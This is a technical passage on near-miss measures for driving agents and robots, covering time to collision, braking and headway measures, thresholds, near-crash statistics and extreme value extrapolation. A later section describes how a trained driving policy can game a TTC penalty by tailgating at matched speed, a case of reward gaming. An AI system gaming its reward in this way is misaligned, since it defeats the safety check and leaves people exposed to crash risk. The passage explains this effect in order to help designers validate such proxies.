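| What happens below the threshold | Lowest TTC | TET | TIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC of 2.9 s for 10 s | 2.9 s | 10 s | 1.0 s² |
| TTC of 1 s for 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 2.0 s² |
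| TTC of 0.2 s for 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.56 s² |

The third episode is the worst by lowest TTC, the first by TET, and the second by TIT. Most people would probably worry most about the third, in which a collision was a fifth of a second away, yet it ranks last on both measures that include duration. TET and TIT are better suited to measuring habits, such as repeatedly closing in on other cars, than single close calls. Both also grow with episode length, so comparing episodes of different lengths requires dividing by duration. Like TTC, neither captures the risk when two cars travel 15 meters apart at equal speed.

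### The braking that would avoid a crash

Required deceleration measures how hard the follower would have to brake to avoid hitting the leader. If the leader keeps a constant speed,

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(\text{closing speed})^2}{2 \times \text{gap}}$$

Required braking differs between the two cases, even though they have the same TTC. The 10-meter gap closing at 5 meters per second requires gentle braking, at 1.25 meters per second squared. The 40-meter gap closing at 20 meters per second requires hard braking, at 5 meters per second squared. Required braking also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at any given TTC it rises in proportion to the closing speed.

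The required deceleration is enough only if braking begins at once. If each driver takes 1 second to react, half of each gap closes before braking begins, and the required decelerations double to 2.5 and 10 meters per second squared. Ordinary tires on a dry road can deliver at most about 10.

The required deceleration is higher still when the leader is braking, because the leader's own deceleration has to be added. In the example with the 15-meter gap, the cars are 12 meters apart and closing at 6 meters per second when the follower starts to brake. The simple formula gives 1.5 meters per second squared, but the follower needs 7.5. The formula printed in the review for this version has a sign error and always returns zero when the leader's speed is constant, so anyone who programs it should derive the formula themselves.

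Whether a required deceleration is dangerous depends on the brakes and the road. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the deceleration the vehicle can achieve. A value of 1 or more means that braking alone cannot prevent the crash. The follower in the example needs 7.5 and can achieve 6, so its brake threat number is 1.25. The crash potential index is for cases where the achievable deceleration is uncertain, such as when the road may be wet. It uses a probability distribution for the achievable deceleration and averages over time the probability that the vehicle cannot brake hard enough.

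The same information can be given in seconds. Time to brake is how long the driver can wait before even full braking would be too late:

$$\text{TTB} = \text{TTC} - \frac{\text{closing speed}}{2\,a_{\max}}$$

Here the leader keeps its speed and the follower can brake at up to a_max. If a_max is 6 meters per second squared, the driver closing at 5 meters per second has 1.6 seconds left, and the driver closing at 20 has 0.3. The faster driver is below two of the limits that *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* lists for this measure from earlier work: 1 second, based on human reaction time, and 0.6 seconds, which human subjects found critical.

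Required deceleration does not account for steering, which can sometimes prevent a crash that braking cannot. It is also zero whenever the gap is not closing, so, like TTC, it does not detect tailgating at equal speed.

Closing speed affects how severe the injuries are as well as whether a collision can be avoided. When two cars of equal mass collide and move on together, the speed of each changes by half the closing speed. The review gives an approximation by Joksch in which the probability of death is this change, divided by 31.74 meters per second, to the fourth power. The probability is about 1% for the car closing at 20 meters per second and about 1 in 26,000 for the car closing at 5. These figures assume that the drivers never brake, but they show how much the risk of death can differ at the same TTC of 2 seconds. A designer who cares about injury therefore has to record severity separately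 from closeness.

### Tailgating

Time headway is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position:

$$\text{THW} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{follower's speed}}$$

Time headway does not depend on whether the gap is closing, so it detects the tailgating that time to collision (TTC) misses. Two cars 15 meters apart at 30 meters per second have a headway of 0.5 seconds. If both brake equally hard from the same speed, the follower avoids a crash only if the headway is at least as long as its reaction time. With a reaction time of 1 second, the follower needs a gap of at least 30 meters at this speed.

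*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that several US driver-training programs consider a headway of less than 2 seconds unsafe. Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, and Swedish police use 1 second as the limit for fines. A designer who uses one of these figures should first check which points on the two vehicles it refers to. Measuring from front bumper to front bumper includes the length of the leading car, which adds 0.17 seconds for a 5-meter car at 30 meters per second.

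Headway fails in the opposite situation, when the follower is much faster than the leader. A car traveling at 30 meters per second, 40 meters behind another, has a headway of 1.3 seconds whether the leader is traveling at 30 meters per second or 10. If the leader is traveling at 10, the car will hit it in 2 seconds unless someone reacts.

Comparing stopping distances covers both situations. If the leader brakes as hard as it can, the follower can stop behind it only if the gap is at least

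$$d_{\min} = v_f\,t_r + \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2a_l}$$

where v is speed, a is braking deceleration, t_r is the follower's reaction time, and the subscripts stand for follower and leader. With equal speeds and equal brakes, the last two terms cancel, leaving the 30 meters found above. If the leader can brake at 8 meters per second squared and the follower only at 6, the required gap is 49 meters. A follower with the stronger brakes needs a further check, since the two vehicles could touch while both are still moving.

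Several measures in the review compare stopping distances in this way. One of them, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets minimum distances both along and across the road and classifies a situation as dangerous when the vehicles violate both. According to the review, RSS misses some braking maneuvers and the effects of road surface, slope and uncertain perception. Stopping-distance measures also assume an emergency stop that may not happen, so they flag many moments in ordinary traffic that end without incident.

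### Paths that cross

When two paths cross, post-encroachment time (PET) measures how narrowly the two road users missed each other. It is the time between the first one leaving the shared area and the second one entering it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second enters}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

The car that cleared a truck's path half a second before the truck arrived had a PET of 0.5 seconds. TTC would have missed this event because, at constant speeds, the two vehicles would never have been in the same place at the same time, so their TTC was infinite throughout. Borsos, Farah and colleagues note in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable* that road users who are not strictly on a collision course may still take evasive action as if they were. Such encounters can be alarming even though TTC does not register them.

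PET is calculated from what actually happened, so it requires no prediction but is available only afterward. It can badly understate a near miss in which someone braked to prevent a collision. If the truck driver makes an emergency stop one meter short of the crossing and waits for 10 seconds, PET is at least 10 seconds. PET also doesn't account for speed, so a truck moving at 20 meters per second and a bicycle moving at 5 can have the same value.

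For a warning during the episode, the designer can predict how close the two bodies will come if both keep their present velocity. Let r be the position of the other body's center relative to the agent's center, w its relative velocity, and R the sum of the two radii. The closest approach then occurs after a time t*, with a clearance d*:

$$t^* = \max\left(0,\; -\frac{r\cdot w}{|w|^2}\right), \qquad d^* = |r + w\,t^*| - R$$

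A result below zero means that the bodies would collide.

Suppose a robot travels east at 1 meter per second. A person 3 meters to the east and 3.8 meters to the south walks north at the same speed, and each has a radius of 0.3 meters. They will collide in 3.3 seconds, which is their time to collision (TTC). If the person starts 10 centimeters farther south, they will miss each other by less than 4 centimeters, and TTC jumps to infinity. The predicted clearance changes only slightly, so it reflects the change in danger much better than TTC does.

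A small predicted clearance can be safe, as when two people pass slowly in a narrow hallway. The review drops this measure for cars turning left across oncoming traffic because it does not adequately reflect the turning car's state, such as its speed. A designer can keep t* alongside d* and examine the speeds separately.

### Lane changes and turns

The simple TTC formula assumes that one vehicle is directly behind the other. To cover lane changes, Guo and colleagues calculate one time along the road and another across it:

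$$\text{TTC}_{\text{lon}} = \frac{s_{\text{lon}} - l}{\Delta v_{\text{lon}}}, \qquad \text{TTC}_{\text{lat}} = \frac{s_{\text{lat}} - w}{\Delta v_{\text{lat}}}$$

s is the distance between matching points on the two cars in a given direction, Δv is the closing speed in that direction, and l and w are the length and width of a car. The time for each direction counts only if the cars would also overlap in the other direction at that moment; otherwise it is infinite. The two-dimensional TTC is the smaller of the two times.

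For example, suppose two cars are each 5 meters long and 2 meters wide. The first travels at 25 meters per second. The second is 25 meters ahead, measured front to front, and 3.5 meters to the side. It travels at 20 meters per second and drifts into the first car's lane at 1 meter per second. The 20-meter gap between them along the road closes in 4 seconds. By then the second car has moved 4 meters sideways, so the cars' centers are only half a meter out of line, and the measure predicts a rear-end crash in 4 seconds. Ordinary TTC would not include the second car until it was in the first car's lane.

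If the two cars instead travel almost side by side at equal speed, 3.5 meters apart center to center, and one drifts toward the other at 0.5 meters per second, the measure predicts a sideswipe in 3 seconds. Braking measures based on the gap ahead would give zero.

The printed overlap test compares a signed distance with the car's width, without taking the absolute value. A program that copies it literally will also predict a collision when the other car has already crossed the lane and is clear on the far side.

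Behera and colleagues note that the method is also limited by its assumption that both vehicles point in the same direction. This is reasonable for a gradual lane change on a highway but not at an intersection or a roundabout. Their version rotates the leading vehicle's speed and dimensions into the follower's frame of reference, and it treats a truck's tractor and trailer as separate bodies with separate headings. In 30 simulated scenarios of a truck with a trailer cutting in front of a car, the new measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, while the earlier method identified 7. This was a small test in one simulator, but the earlier method's failures are what we would expect from its assumption.

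In a simulator, a designer can avoid most of these special cases by moving the objects' actual shapes along their predicted paths and checking when they first touch. This takes more computation, and the result is still only as accurate as the predicted paths.

### Where to set the threshold

To count near misses, a designer has to decide how low a value must be to qualify. Published thresholds for time-to-collision (TTC) differ by a factor of more than ten. Ferrag and colleagues apply thresholds of 0.5 seconds for "unsafe" and 1.0 second for "near-miss" to the lowest TTC in an episode. Zhu and colleagues found values from 1.5 to 5 seconds in earlier traffic research and chose 7 seconds for their own car-following agent. *SAINT-ACC* (Das and Won, 2021), a study of adaptive cruise control, cites fixed thresholds of 1.8 and 4 seconds in other learning systems.

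The required-deceleration formula makes these numbers easier to compare. The last two columns show how hard a car must already brake, in meters per second squared, at the moment when its TTC reaches the threshold:

| TTC threshold | Where it comes from | Closing at 5 m/s | Closing at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | AgentDrive, "unsafe" | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.0 s | AgentDrive, "near-miss" | 2.5 | 10.0 |
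| 1.5 s | Low end of earlier traffic research | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.8 s | Lane-changing agent cited by Das and Won | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 s | Car-following agent cited by Das and Won | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 s | High end of earlier traffic research | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 s | Zhu and colleagues' car-following agent | 0.4 | 1.4 |

At a closing speed of 20 meters per second, a car that reaches a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold of 0.5 seconds can no longer avoid the crash by braking, and even at 1 second it would need nearly perfect grip. A 7-second threshold flags situations that very gentle braking would resolve. No single TTC threshold seems suitable for both parking lots and highways.

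Ferrag and colleagues describe their thresholds as consistent with established traffic-safety standards, though both are below the range that Zhu and colleagues report. AgentDrive also does not use the near-miss threshold to label outcomes. An episode counts as unsafe if it includes a collision, a red-light violation or a TTC below 0.5 seconds. A car that gets within 0.8 seconds of a collision, but stops at the red light and crosses on green, is therefore labelled "safe_goal".

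The 7-second threshold has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the drivers and traffic it was drawn from. Zhu and colleagues took it from 1,341 car-following events recorded on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California one afternoon in 2005, where it marks the lowest 10% of TTC values. More cautious drivers would have produced a higher threshold, even though the physics of a crash would have been the same. When they assessed their agent, they called an event dangerous if its lowest TTC was below 5 seconds, and 35% of the human-driven events met that definition. It is probably too broad to single out near misses.

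The choice involves a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. When Das and Won varied the threshold of a simulated cruise-control system, lower values led to more near collisions and higher values slowed the traffic. But they counted a gap below 2.5 meters as a near collision only if the follower was faster than the leader. A test that uses this definition cannot show that time to collision (TTC) misses tailgating at equal speed, because the definition excludes those cases too.

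The designer can instead base the threshold on what the agent can do. If a delivery robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and can brake at 2 meters per second squared, a time to brake below 0.3 seconds means it can no longer stop in time, so the threshold should be somewhat higher. The designer still has to check against data whether events below the threshold go along with more crashes.

### Robots that work near people

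Homes and workplaces have no lanes, and people there change direction without warning, so a prediction of constant speed and course is weaker than it is on a road. Industrial safety standards rely instead on distances that allow for a person who approaches quickly. According to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 calculates the separation between people and dangerous machinery as

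$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

K reflects how fast a body or limb approaches, and T is the time the machine takes to stop. The other two terms are allowances, for example for a hand that reaches past the sensor. S must be at least 100 millimeters. If K is 2,000 millimeters per second, one of the values in the standard, and the machine takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the first term alone is 600 millimeters.

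A robot that moves toward the person needs more room. If the person walks at speed v_h, and the robot moves at v_r, reacts after t_r and brakes at a, then the distance they cover together before the robot stops is

$$S = v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r\,t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

This is ordinary mechanics, not the text of a standard, and it omits allowances for sensor error. If a person walks at 1.5 meters per second and a robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 meters per second squared, S is 1.25 meters when the robot moves at 1 meter per second and 0.38 meters when it moves at 0.25 meters per second. At an actual clearance of 0.8 meters, the fast robot is 45 centimeters too close and the slow one has 42 centimeters to spare. Clearance minus S is therefore a better measure of closeness than clearance alone, and a robot can increase it by slowing down as well as by moving away.

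For industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, part of ISO 10218, covers speed limits, stopping and minimum separation distances. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, this part now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. One method it describes, speed and separation monitoring, keeps a protective distance between person and robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, excludes consumer products and service robots, so household robots fall outside the standard. A designer of home robots can use the same reasoning, but cannot assume that distances chosen for trained factory workers will protect a toddler.

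Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that stops abruptly while carrying a pot of soup may spill it on the person it stopped to avoid.

Another method in the industrial standard, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits how hard it can be. A care robot that helps someone out of bed also has to touch them, so its clearance is zero by design, and neither clearance nor TTC can distinguish a gentle grip from a painful one. A more useful measure is the peak force or pressure as a share of the limit for the part of the body being touched. An episode that peaks at 95% of the limit is a kind of near miss, unlike one that peaks at 40%.

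For heat, the designer can similarly record how far a surface's temperature is below the level that would burn skin in the time someone is likely to touch it. If the temperature is rising, dividing the remaining difference by the rate of increase gives the time to the limit. A heating plate that is 10 degrees below its limit and warming by 2 degrees a minute will reach it in 5 minutes. This measure has the same form as TTC and the same weakness, because it is infinite for a plate that is one degree below the limit but not warming.

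### Hazards without motion

Suppose a kitchen robot puts a pan of hot oil down near the edge of a counter and drives away. Nothing is approaching the pan, so time to collision (TTC) is undefined. The robot's clearance from the pan is irrelevant too, since the danger is that someone will knock the pan over.

The measure should reflect how small a disturbance would cause harm. A pan tips over once its center of mass passes the edge of the counter. If the center is 3 centimeters inside the edge, a push of 3 centimeters is enough, but if it is 20 centimeters inside, an accidental nudge probably won't tip it. As with robot A's clearance, the designer should compare this distance with the likely disturbances, which are larger in a busy family kitchen than in an empty one. A handle that sticks out over the edge makes a large disturbance more likely, so the designer may want to record overhanging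 handles separately.

Such hazards can also outlast the episode. If the simulation ends when the robot finishes its task, the pan has spent only a few seconds near the edge, but in a real kitchen it could stay there for an hour. The designer therefore has to check how the agent leaves its surroundings, as well as how close it came to an accident while it was moving. The same applies to knives left on the floor and cellar doors left open.

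The table below lists common types of hazard, with a first measure for each and a danger that this measure would miss on its own.

| Hazard | Measure to start with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed object beside the agent's path | Minimum clearance divided by the expected position error | Speed and severity of a possible impact |
| Slower or stopped vehicle ahead | Required deceleration as a share of available braking, or time to brake | Tailgating at equal speed |
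| Vehicle ahead at about the same speed | Time headway, or gap compared with stopping distance | Headway alone misses a fast approach |
| Traffic on a crossing path | PET afterward; predicted closest clearance during the episode | PET misses crashes that hard braking prevented |
| Vehicle that changes lanes or turns | Two-dimensional TTC that allows for different headings | Sudden changes of speed or direction |
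| Repeated close following while gaining on others | TIT, divided by the length of the episode | Single, very brief close calls |
| Person near a moving robot | Clearance minus the speed-dependent separation distance | Harm caused by the stop itself |
| Intended contact with a person | Peak force or pressure as a share of the limit | Harm from heat or sharp edges |
| Hot surface | Temperature below the burn limit, with likely contact time | How likely anyone is to touch it |
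| Forbidden area with no solid object | Distance from the agent's surface to the boundary, with time to reach it | How harmful entry would be |
| Unstable object left behind | Smallest push that would make it fall, checked at the end of the episode | How many people will pass by, and for how long |

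## Testing whether near misses predict harm

A designer still has to test whether a chosen measure of closeness predicts harm. Training an agent to keep a larger clearance or a longer time to collision (TTC) is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer or milder contacts. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) name two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes. Both must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together, ideally in a fixed ratio.

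They illustrate the first condition with a workplace where a machine often injures people's hands and objects occasionally fall from the roof and kill someone. Hand injuries are more frequent but useless for predicting the deaths, because a guard on the machine would reduce hand injuries without stopping objects from falling.

Their example for the second condition uses invented numbers. Suppose the driver was distracted in 10 of 15 crashes, but in 50 of 150 samples of ordinary driving. The odds of distraction are then four times as high in crashes as in ordinary driving. Now add 45 near misses to the crashes. If there are three near misses per crash, whether or not the driver is distracted, the odds ratio is still 4, and the larger sample makes it more precise. But if distracted drivers have 1.5 near misses per crash and attentive drivers have 6, the odds ratio falls to 1.4, which is too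 close to 1 to distinguish from no effect in a sample this size. Distraction is as dangerous as before, but adding the near misses hides the danger because a distracted driver's close calls more often end in a crash.

### The accident triangle

The idea that small mishaps predict large ones comes from industrial safety. Heinrich's triangle, in the 1959 version that Guo, Klauer and colleagues reproduce, has 300 unsafe acts at the base, 29 minor injuries above them and one major injury at the top. Its lesson was that reducing minor injuries would also reduce severe ones.

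Reducing minor events makes severe ones less likely only if both have the same causes, and often they don't. A kitchen robot might spill water every day and leave the gas on once a year. Training it to stop spilling would greatly reduce the number of mishaps without making an explosion any less likely.

### Crashes and near-crashes in the same cars

The best-known comparison of near misses and crashes on the road uses the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put cameras, radar and accelerometers in the cars of 100 commuters around Washington, D.C., and recorded their driving for about a year. Software flagged unusual moments, such as braking at 0.6 g or more, and staff checked over 110,000 of them on video. They found 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes with complete data.

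In this study, a near-crash is an event in which someone has to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. A crash is any contact that measurably transfers energy. More than half of the crashes (36) were light touches or tire strikes, and only 5 led to an injury or a police-reported airbag deployment. The results are therefore better evidence about contact in general than about serious harm.

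Guo, Klauer and colleagues could not test directly whether crashes and near-crashes had the same causes, so they compared the factors that contributed to each event, such as drowsiness or an icy road. No factor appeared only in crashes, and the average number of factors was similar, at 2.04 per crash and 2.14 per near-crash. Conflicts with the vehicle ahead were an exception, averaging 2.93 factors per crash and 2.27 per near-crash.

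Near-crashes differed most clearly from crashes in how the driver reacted. Drivers took evasive action in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they did so in 100% of near-crashes and 36% of crashes. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an event usually counts as a near-crash only if someone reacted sharply. The same definition would exclude a robot that passes one centimeter from a pillar without braking or swerving. Results about near-crashes therefore may not apply to near misses in the wider sense used here.

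The evidence on frequency is mixed. Each additional near-crash that a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency, so drivers with many close calls did tend to crash more. But the ratio varied greatly with the type of conflict:

| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
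| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| No other vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| All types, including others | 69 | 761 | 11 |

A total count of near misses can therefore be badly misleading. If a new driving aid prevented every conflict with vehicles in the next lane, near-crashes would fall by 15%, but it would prevent only one crash in 69. An aid that prevented all conflicts with obstacles and all conflicts involving no other vehicle would reduce near-crashes by only 7% but crashes by 48%, although most of those crashes were trivial. Designers should calculate a separate ratio for each type of hazard.

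The ratio also changed with traffic density, road layout and road surface. It showed no significant change with age, gender, lighting or weather, but with only 69 crashes a real difference could easily go undetected. When Guo, Klauer and colleagues added near-crashes to the crash data, they always got a lower estimate of a factor's danger than from crashes alone. They consider this acceptable for small studies, since any factor that still looks dangerous is probably at least that dangerous.

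One way to handle a varying ratio is to model it. Wu and Jovanis (2012), in *Crashes and Crash-Surrogate Events*, let the ratio depend on the circumstances of each event and found reasonable agreement between predicted and observed crashes, though they had only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes. Another way is to be more selective about which near misses to count. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* grades near-crashes by severity and concludes they are useful for modeling events of high and moderate severity.

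### Extrapolating from close calls to contact

Using a ratio to estimate crashes from near misses requires crash data, which a new agent doesn't have. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme values such as record floods, can instead use how close the near misses came to estimate how often one would end in a crash.

The analyst records the closest approach in every pass or encounter, then keeps only the extreme ones. The block maxima method keeps the closest approach in each interval, for example every 15 minutes. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every approach closer than a chosen limit. Each method has a family of curves that fits the extremes of many different distributions, so the analyst doesn't need to know the distribution of ordinary values. The analyst then fits a curve to the extremes and uses it to estimate the probability of contact.

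For the threshold method, let h be the chosen clearance and p the share of passes that come closer than h. Among these passes, the probability of coming closer than h by more than a distance y is approximately

$$\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where the scale s reflects how far passes typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. Contact occurs when y equals h, so

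$$P(\text{contact}) \approx p\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{h}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

When ξ is zero, this becomes p times e to the power −h/s. When ξ is negative, the tail ends s/|ξ| beyond the threshold. If it ends before contact, the estimated probability is exactly zero.

Robot A, which planned to pass a machine with 8 centimeters of clearance, provides a test with a known answer. In 1,000 simulated passes, it came within 4 centimeters of the machine about 23 times, so h is 4 and p is 0.023. On those passes it came closer than the threshold by 0.75 centimeters on average. This average fixes the scale at 0.75 × (1 − ξ), and the estimate then depends only on the shape:

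| Shape ξ | Estimated contacts per 100,000 passes |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 3 |
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 22 |

The true rate in the simulator is 3 per 100,000. A shape of about −0.1 fits this robot's errors best, so the method would work well here with plenty of data. But with only 23 close passes, the standard error of the shape is about 0.2, and all four rows of the table are plausible. The result is still useful because every figure in the table is far below 300 per 100,000, the lowest rate that 1,000 passes without contact can rule out alone.

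This extrapolation assumes that contacts belong to the same smooth tail as the near misses. That would be wrong if the robot had an emergency stop that worked only below 2 centimeters, or a sensor that stopped detecting objects at that distance. The method also assumes that close approaches are independent, so ten readings from one slow pass should not count as ten near misses. Finally, it assumes that conditions stay the same. Using simulated passes, it can at best recover the simulator's contact rate of 3 per 100,000. In deployment, where the robot's position error was twice as large, the rate was about 2,300 per 100,000.

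### How the predictions compared with real crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, applied the block method to collisions between vehicles on crossing paths. They filmed 12 intersections with traffic lights for about 8 hours each and used post-encroachment time (PET) to measure how narrowly vehicles missed each other. They then compared their estimates with the number of daytime right-angle collisions in four years. Six of the intersections show the range of results:

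| Observed crashes | Estimated crashes | 90% interval of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 0 to 636 |
| 7 | 387 | 15 to 1,639 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 to 453 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 to 123 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 to 30 |

Of the 12 estimates, five fell within the 95% range of chance variation around the observed count. Two more were zero at intersections that had one crash, a small error in practice. The other five were clearly wrong.

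The method estimated zero crashes at six intersections, but drivers had crashed at five of them. At all six, the fitted shape was below −0.3, so the curve ended before it reached contact, as in the first row of robot A's table. The estimate of 387 was far too high because traffic often backed up into that intersection at rush hour, and cars creeping through the queue produced many very short PETs at low speed. Songchitruksa and Tarko removed the slowest crossings, but the estimate was still far too high. They attribute the wide intervals to the short filming time and calculate, from simulated data, that a few weeks of observation would give intervals about as narrow as those from three years of crash counts. Longer filming alone would not fix the problem with the queues.

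A more serious failure came from the 100-Car data. *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, by Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, examined rear-end conflicts, where 29 of 384 near-crashes had radar signals good enough to determine the lowest TTC. The curve fitted to these near-crashes predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but the drivers had 14.

The near-crashes were a poor sample of the situations that led to crashes. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while the near-crashes with a usable TTC all happened at higher speeds. The software used to find near-crashes probably contributed to this, since a driver who rolls gently toward the next car in a queue doesn't brake hard enough to trigger it. Jonasson and colleagues also found no link between how close a near-crash came to a collision and either the car's speed or the time the driver spent looking away within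 a three-second window. They did find signs of a link with the length of the off-road glance that overlapped the event, but 29 events are too few to settle either question.

The result appears to contradict Guo, Klauer and colleagues, who used data from the same cars and found no sign that crashes and near misses had different causes. But two events can share a contributing factor, such as distraction, and still differ in speed, traffic and outcome, so similar lists of factors are weaker evidence than a correct prediction of the number of crashes.

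A more recent test had better results. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds, England. They compared a standard rule-based driver model with one that had learned from over 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. For each model, they ran five simulated hours per intersection and fitted a curve to the lowest TTC values to predict the crash rate. The learned model's predictions were within the 95% range of the police-reported crash rate at all five intersections when they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, and at three when they pooled the hours before fitting.

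This is encouraging, because the method used no crash records. But the actual rates, between 0.3 and 2.7 crashes a year, come from only three years of data, so the ranges are very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five ranges. The predictions scale up a weekday rush hour as if it were typical of the whole year. The printed conversion formula omits the number of conflicts that crossed the threshold in each simulated hour. A designer who copies the formula should include that number, because the fitted probability applies to a single such conflict.

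The rule-based drivers produced no useful predictions. They followed nearly identical paths, and their lowest TTC values were too clumped for a smooth tail to fit. The predictions were statistically invalid at four intersections and zero at the fifth. Earlier studies had succeeded with the same rule-based model after calibrating it to each intersection, which Liu and colleagues chose not to do.

Counting the learned drivers' simulated crashes predicted real crashes much less accurately than extrapolating from their near misses did. At three intersections they had no crashes. At the other two they had 1 and 27 crashes in five hours, which scale up to 1,752 and 47,304 a year. Real drivers at the second of these intersections had fewer than three a year. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from many near misses but hardly any crashes, so it could imitate how people get into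 conflicts but not how they then fail to avoid a crash.

All three tests predict crashes between human drivers. The method also appeals to developers of autonomous vehicles because, as *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) explains, their vehicles would otherwise have to drive extremely long distances without incident to demonstrate safety. However, the link between near misses and crashes may be different for these vehicles.

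### When the driver is a trained policy

The number of near misses per crash depends on how often the driver recovers. Drivers in the 100-Car study avoided contact in 761 of 830 dangerous events, or 92%. A trained policy never gets drowsy and may react faster than a person, but it can respond badly to situations that were rare in training.

Suppose that an automated car gets into 415 dangerous events, half as many as the human drivers, but recovers from only 80% of them. It then has 332 near misses, 56% fewer than the drivers, and 83 contacts, 20% more. Someone who applied the human ratio of 11 near misses per contact would expect only 30 contacts.

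Training the policy against the proxy creates another problem. Human drivers who rarely have short TTCs may well also keep longer following distances, because cautious people do both. But a policy penalized only when TTC drops below 3 seconds can avoid the penalty without keeping a long distance. It can follow at 15 meters and match the other car's speed exactly, which may earn more reward than staying far behind. If the car ahead then brakes hard, the follower will hit it, as in the earlier example of two cars 15 meters apart. Training can therefore reduce the number of short TTCs while leaving a risk of collision that TTC doesn't measure.

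Economists call this effect Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A proxy is therefore unsuitable as the only test of a policy trained on it. Mirbakhsh and Azizi (2024), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement by Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a traffic-light controller to reduce waiting time, emissions and the number of conflicts with a TTC below 3 seconds. They report over 16% fewer conflicts than with conventional signals. This shows that the training worked, but not whether the new signals would prevent crashes.

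Optimizing for a proxy can also reduce harm. Training Hao's robot arm to keep more clearance from two pillars made it reach its goal safely far more often when the pillars were enlarged. This is better evidence than a larger clearance alone, because Hao counted collisions under conditions the arm had not met in training. But both measurements covered only the hand, so they would not have shown whether the new policy kept the hand clear by swinging the elbow into the pillars.

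Training can also invalidate an extreme value estimate. If a penalty starts at 4 centimeters, the policy may learn to pass at just over 4. There would then be few closer passes to fit, and the curve fitted to the old policy would no longer apply. A policy that always takes the same path in the same situation may also produce clumps like those of the rule-based drivers in Leeds. The designer has to refit the curve after each round of training and check that it still matches the data.

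### Checking a proxy in a simulator

According to Behera and colleagues, researchers usually validate a new surrogate safety measure either against historical crash data or in simulation. A newly trained agent has no crash history, so the designer has to use a simulator. It has the advantage that contacts there hurt nobody, and the designer can provoke as many as the comparison requires. A reasonable procedure is as follows:

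1. Define harm independently of the proxy. Count every contact between any part of the agent and a hazard, and record the speed or force. Make the objects solid, so that the agent can't pass through them.
2. Collect 10 to 20 different policies, from different random seeds, stages of training and penalty weights. Train some of them with the proxy in the reward and some without it.
3. Run every policy with the simulator's normal noise and record the proxy, separately for each type of hazard.
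4. Run the same policies again with added disturbances, such as position errors, delayed actions, weaker brakes, larger obstacles and people who suddenly change direction. Increase each disturbance until contacts occur in a few percent of episodes. At 5%, 1,000 episodes produce about 50 contacts, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%.
5. Check whether the policies that looked worse in step 3 had more contacts in step 4. First establish the relationship using only the policies trained without the proxy. Then see whether it correctly predicts the contact rates of the policies trained with it.
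6. Examine the contacts of policies that the proxy had rated as safe, and find out what it missed.

If the relationship in step 5 holds for the first group of policies but not for the second, the proxy describes risk correctly until training starts to exploit it. The designer can still use it to monitor agents trained in other ways, but shouldn't put it in the reward without a second measure that captures the risk it misses.

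Trying several kinds of disturbance is important because each reveals different weaknesses. Suppose that robot C drives straight at the machine at 1 meter per second and turns sharply away with 15 centimeters to spare. Judged by clearance, C is safer than robot A, which drives alongside the machine at a distance of 8 centimeters. A test with larger sideways errors would support this ranking. Errors with a standard deviation of 4 centimeters cause contact in about 2% of A's passes and only 0.01% of C's. But if every action takes effect 0.2 seconds late, C travels another 20 centimeters before it turns and hits the machine every time, while A is hardly affected. Recording the lowest TTC together with clearance would expose the problem, because C's TTC falls to 0.15 seconds before it turns.

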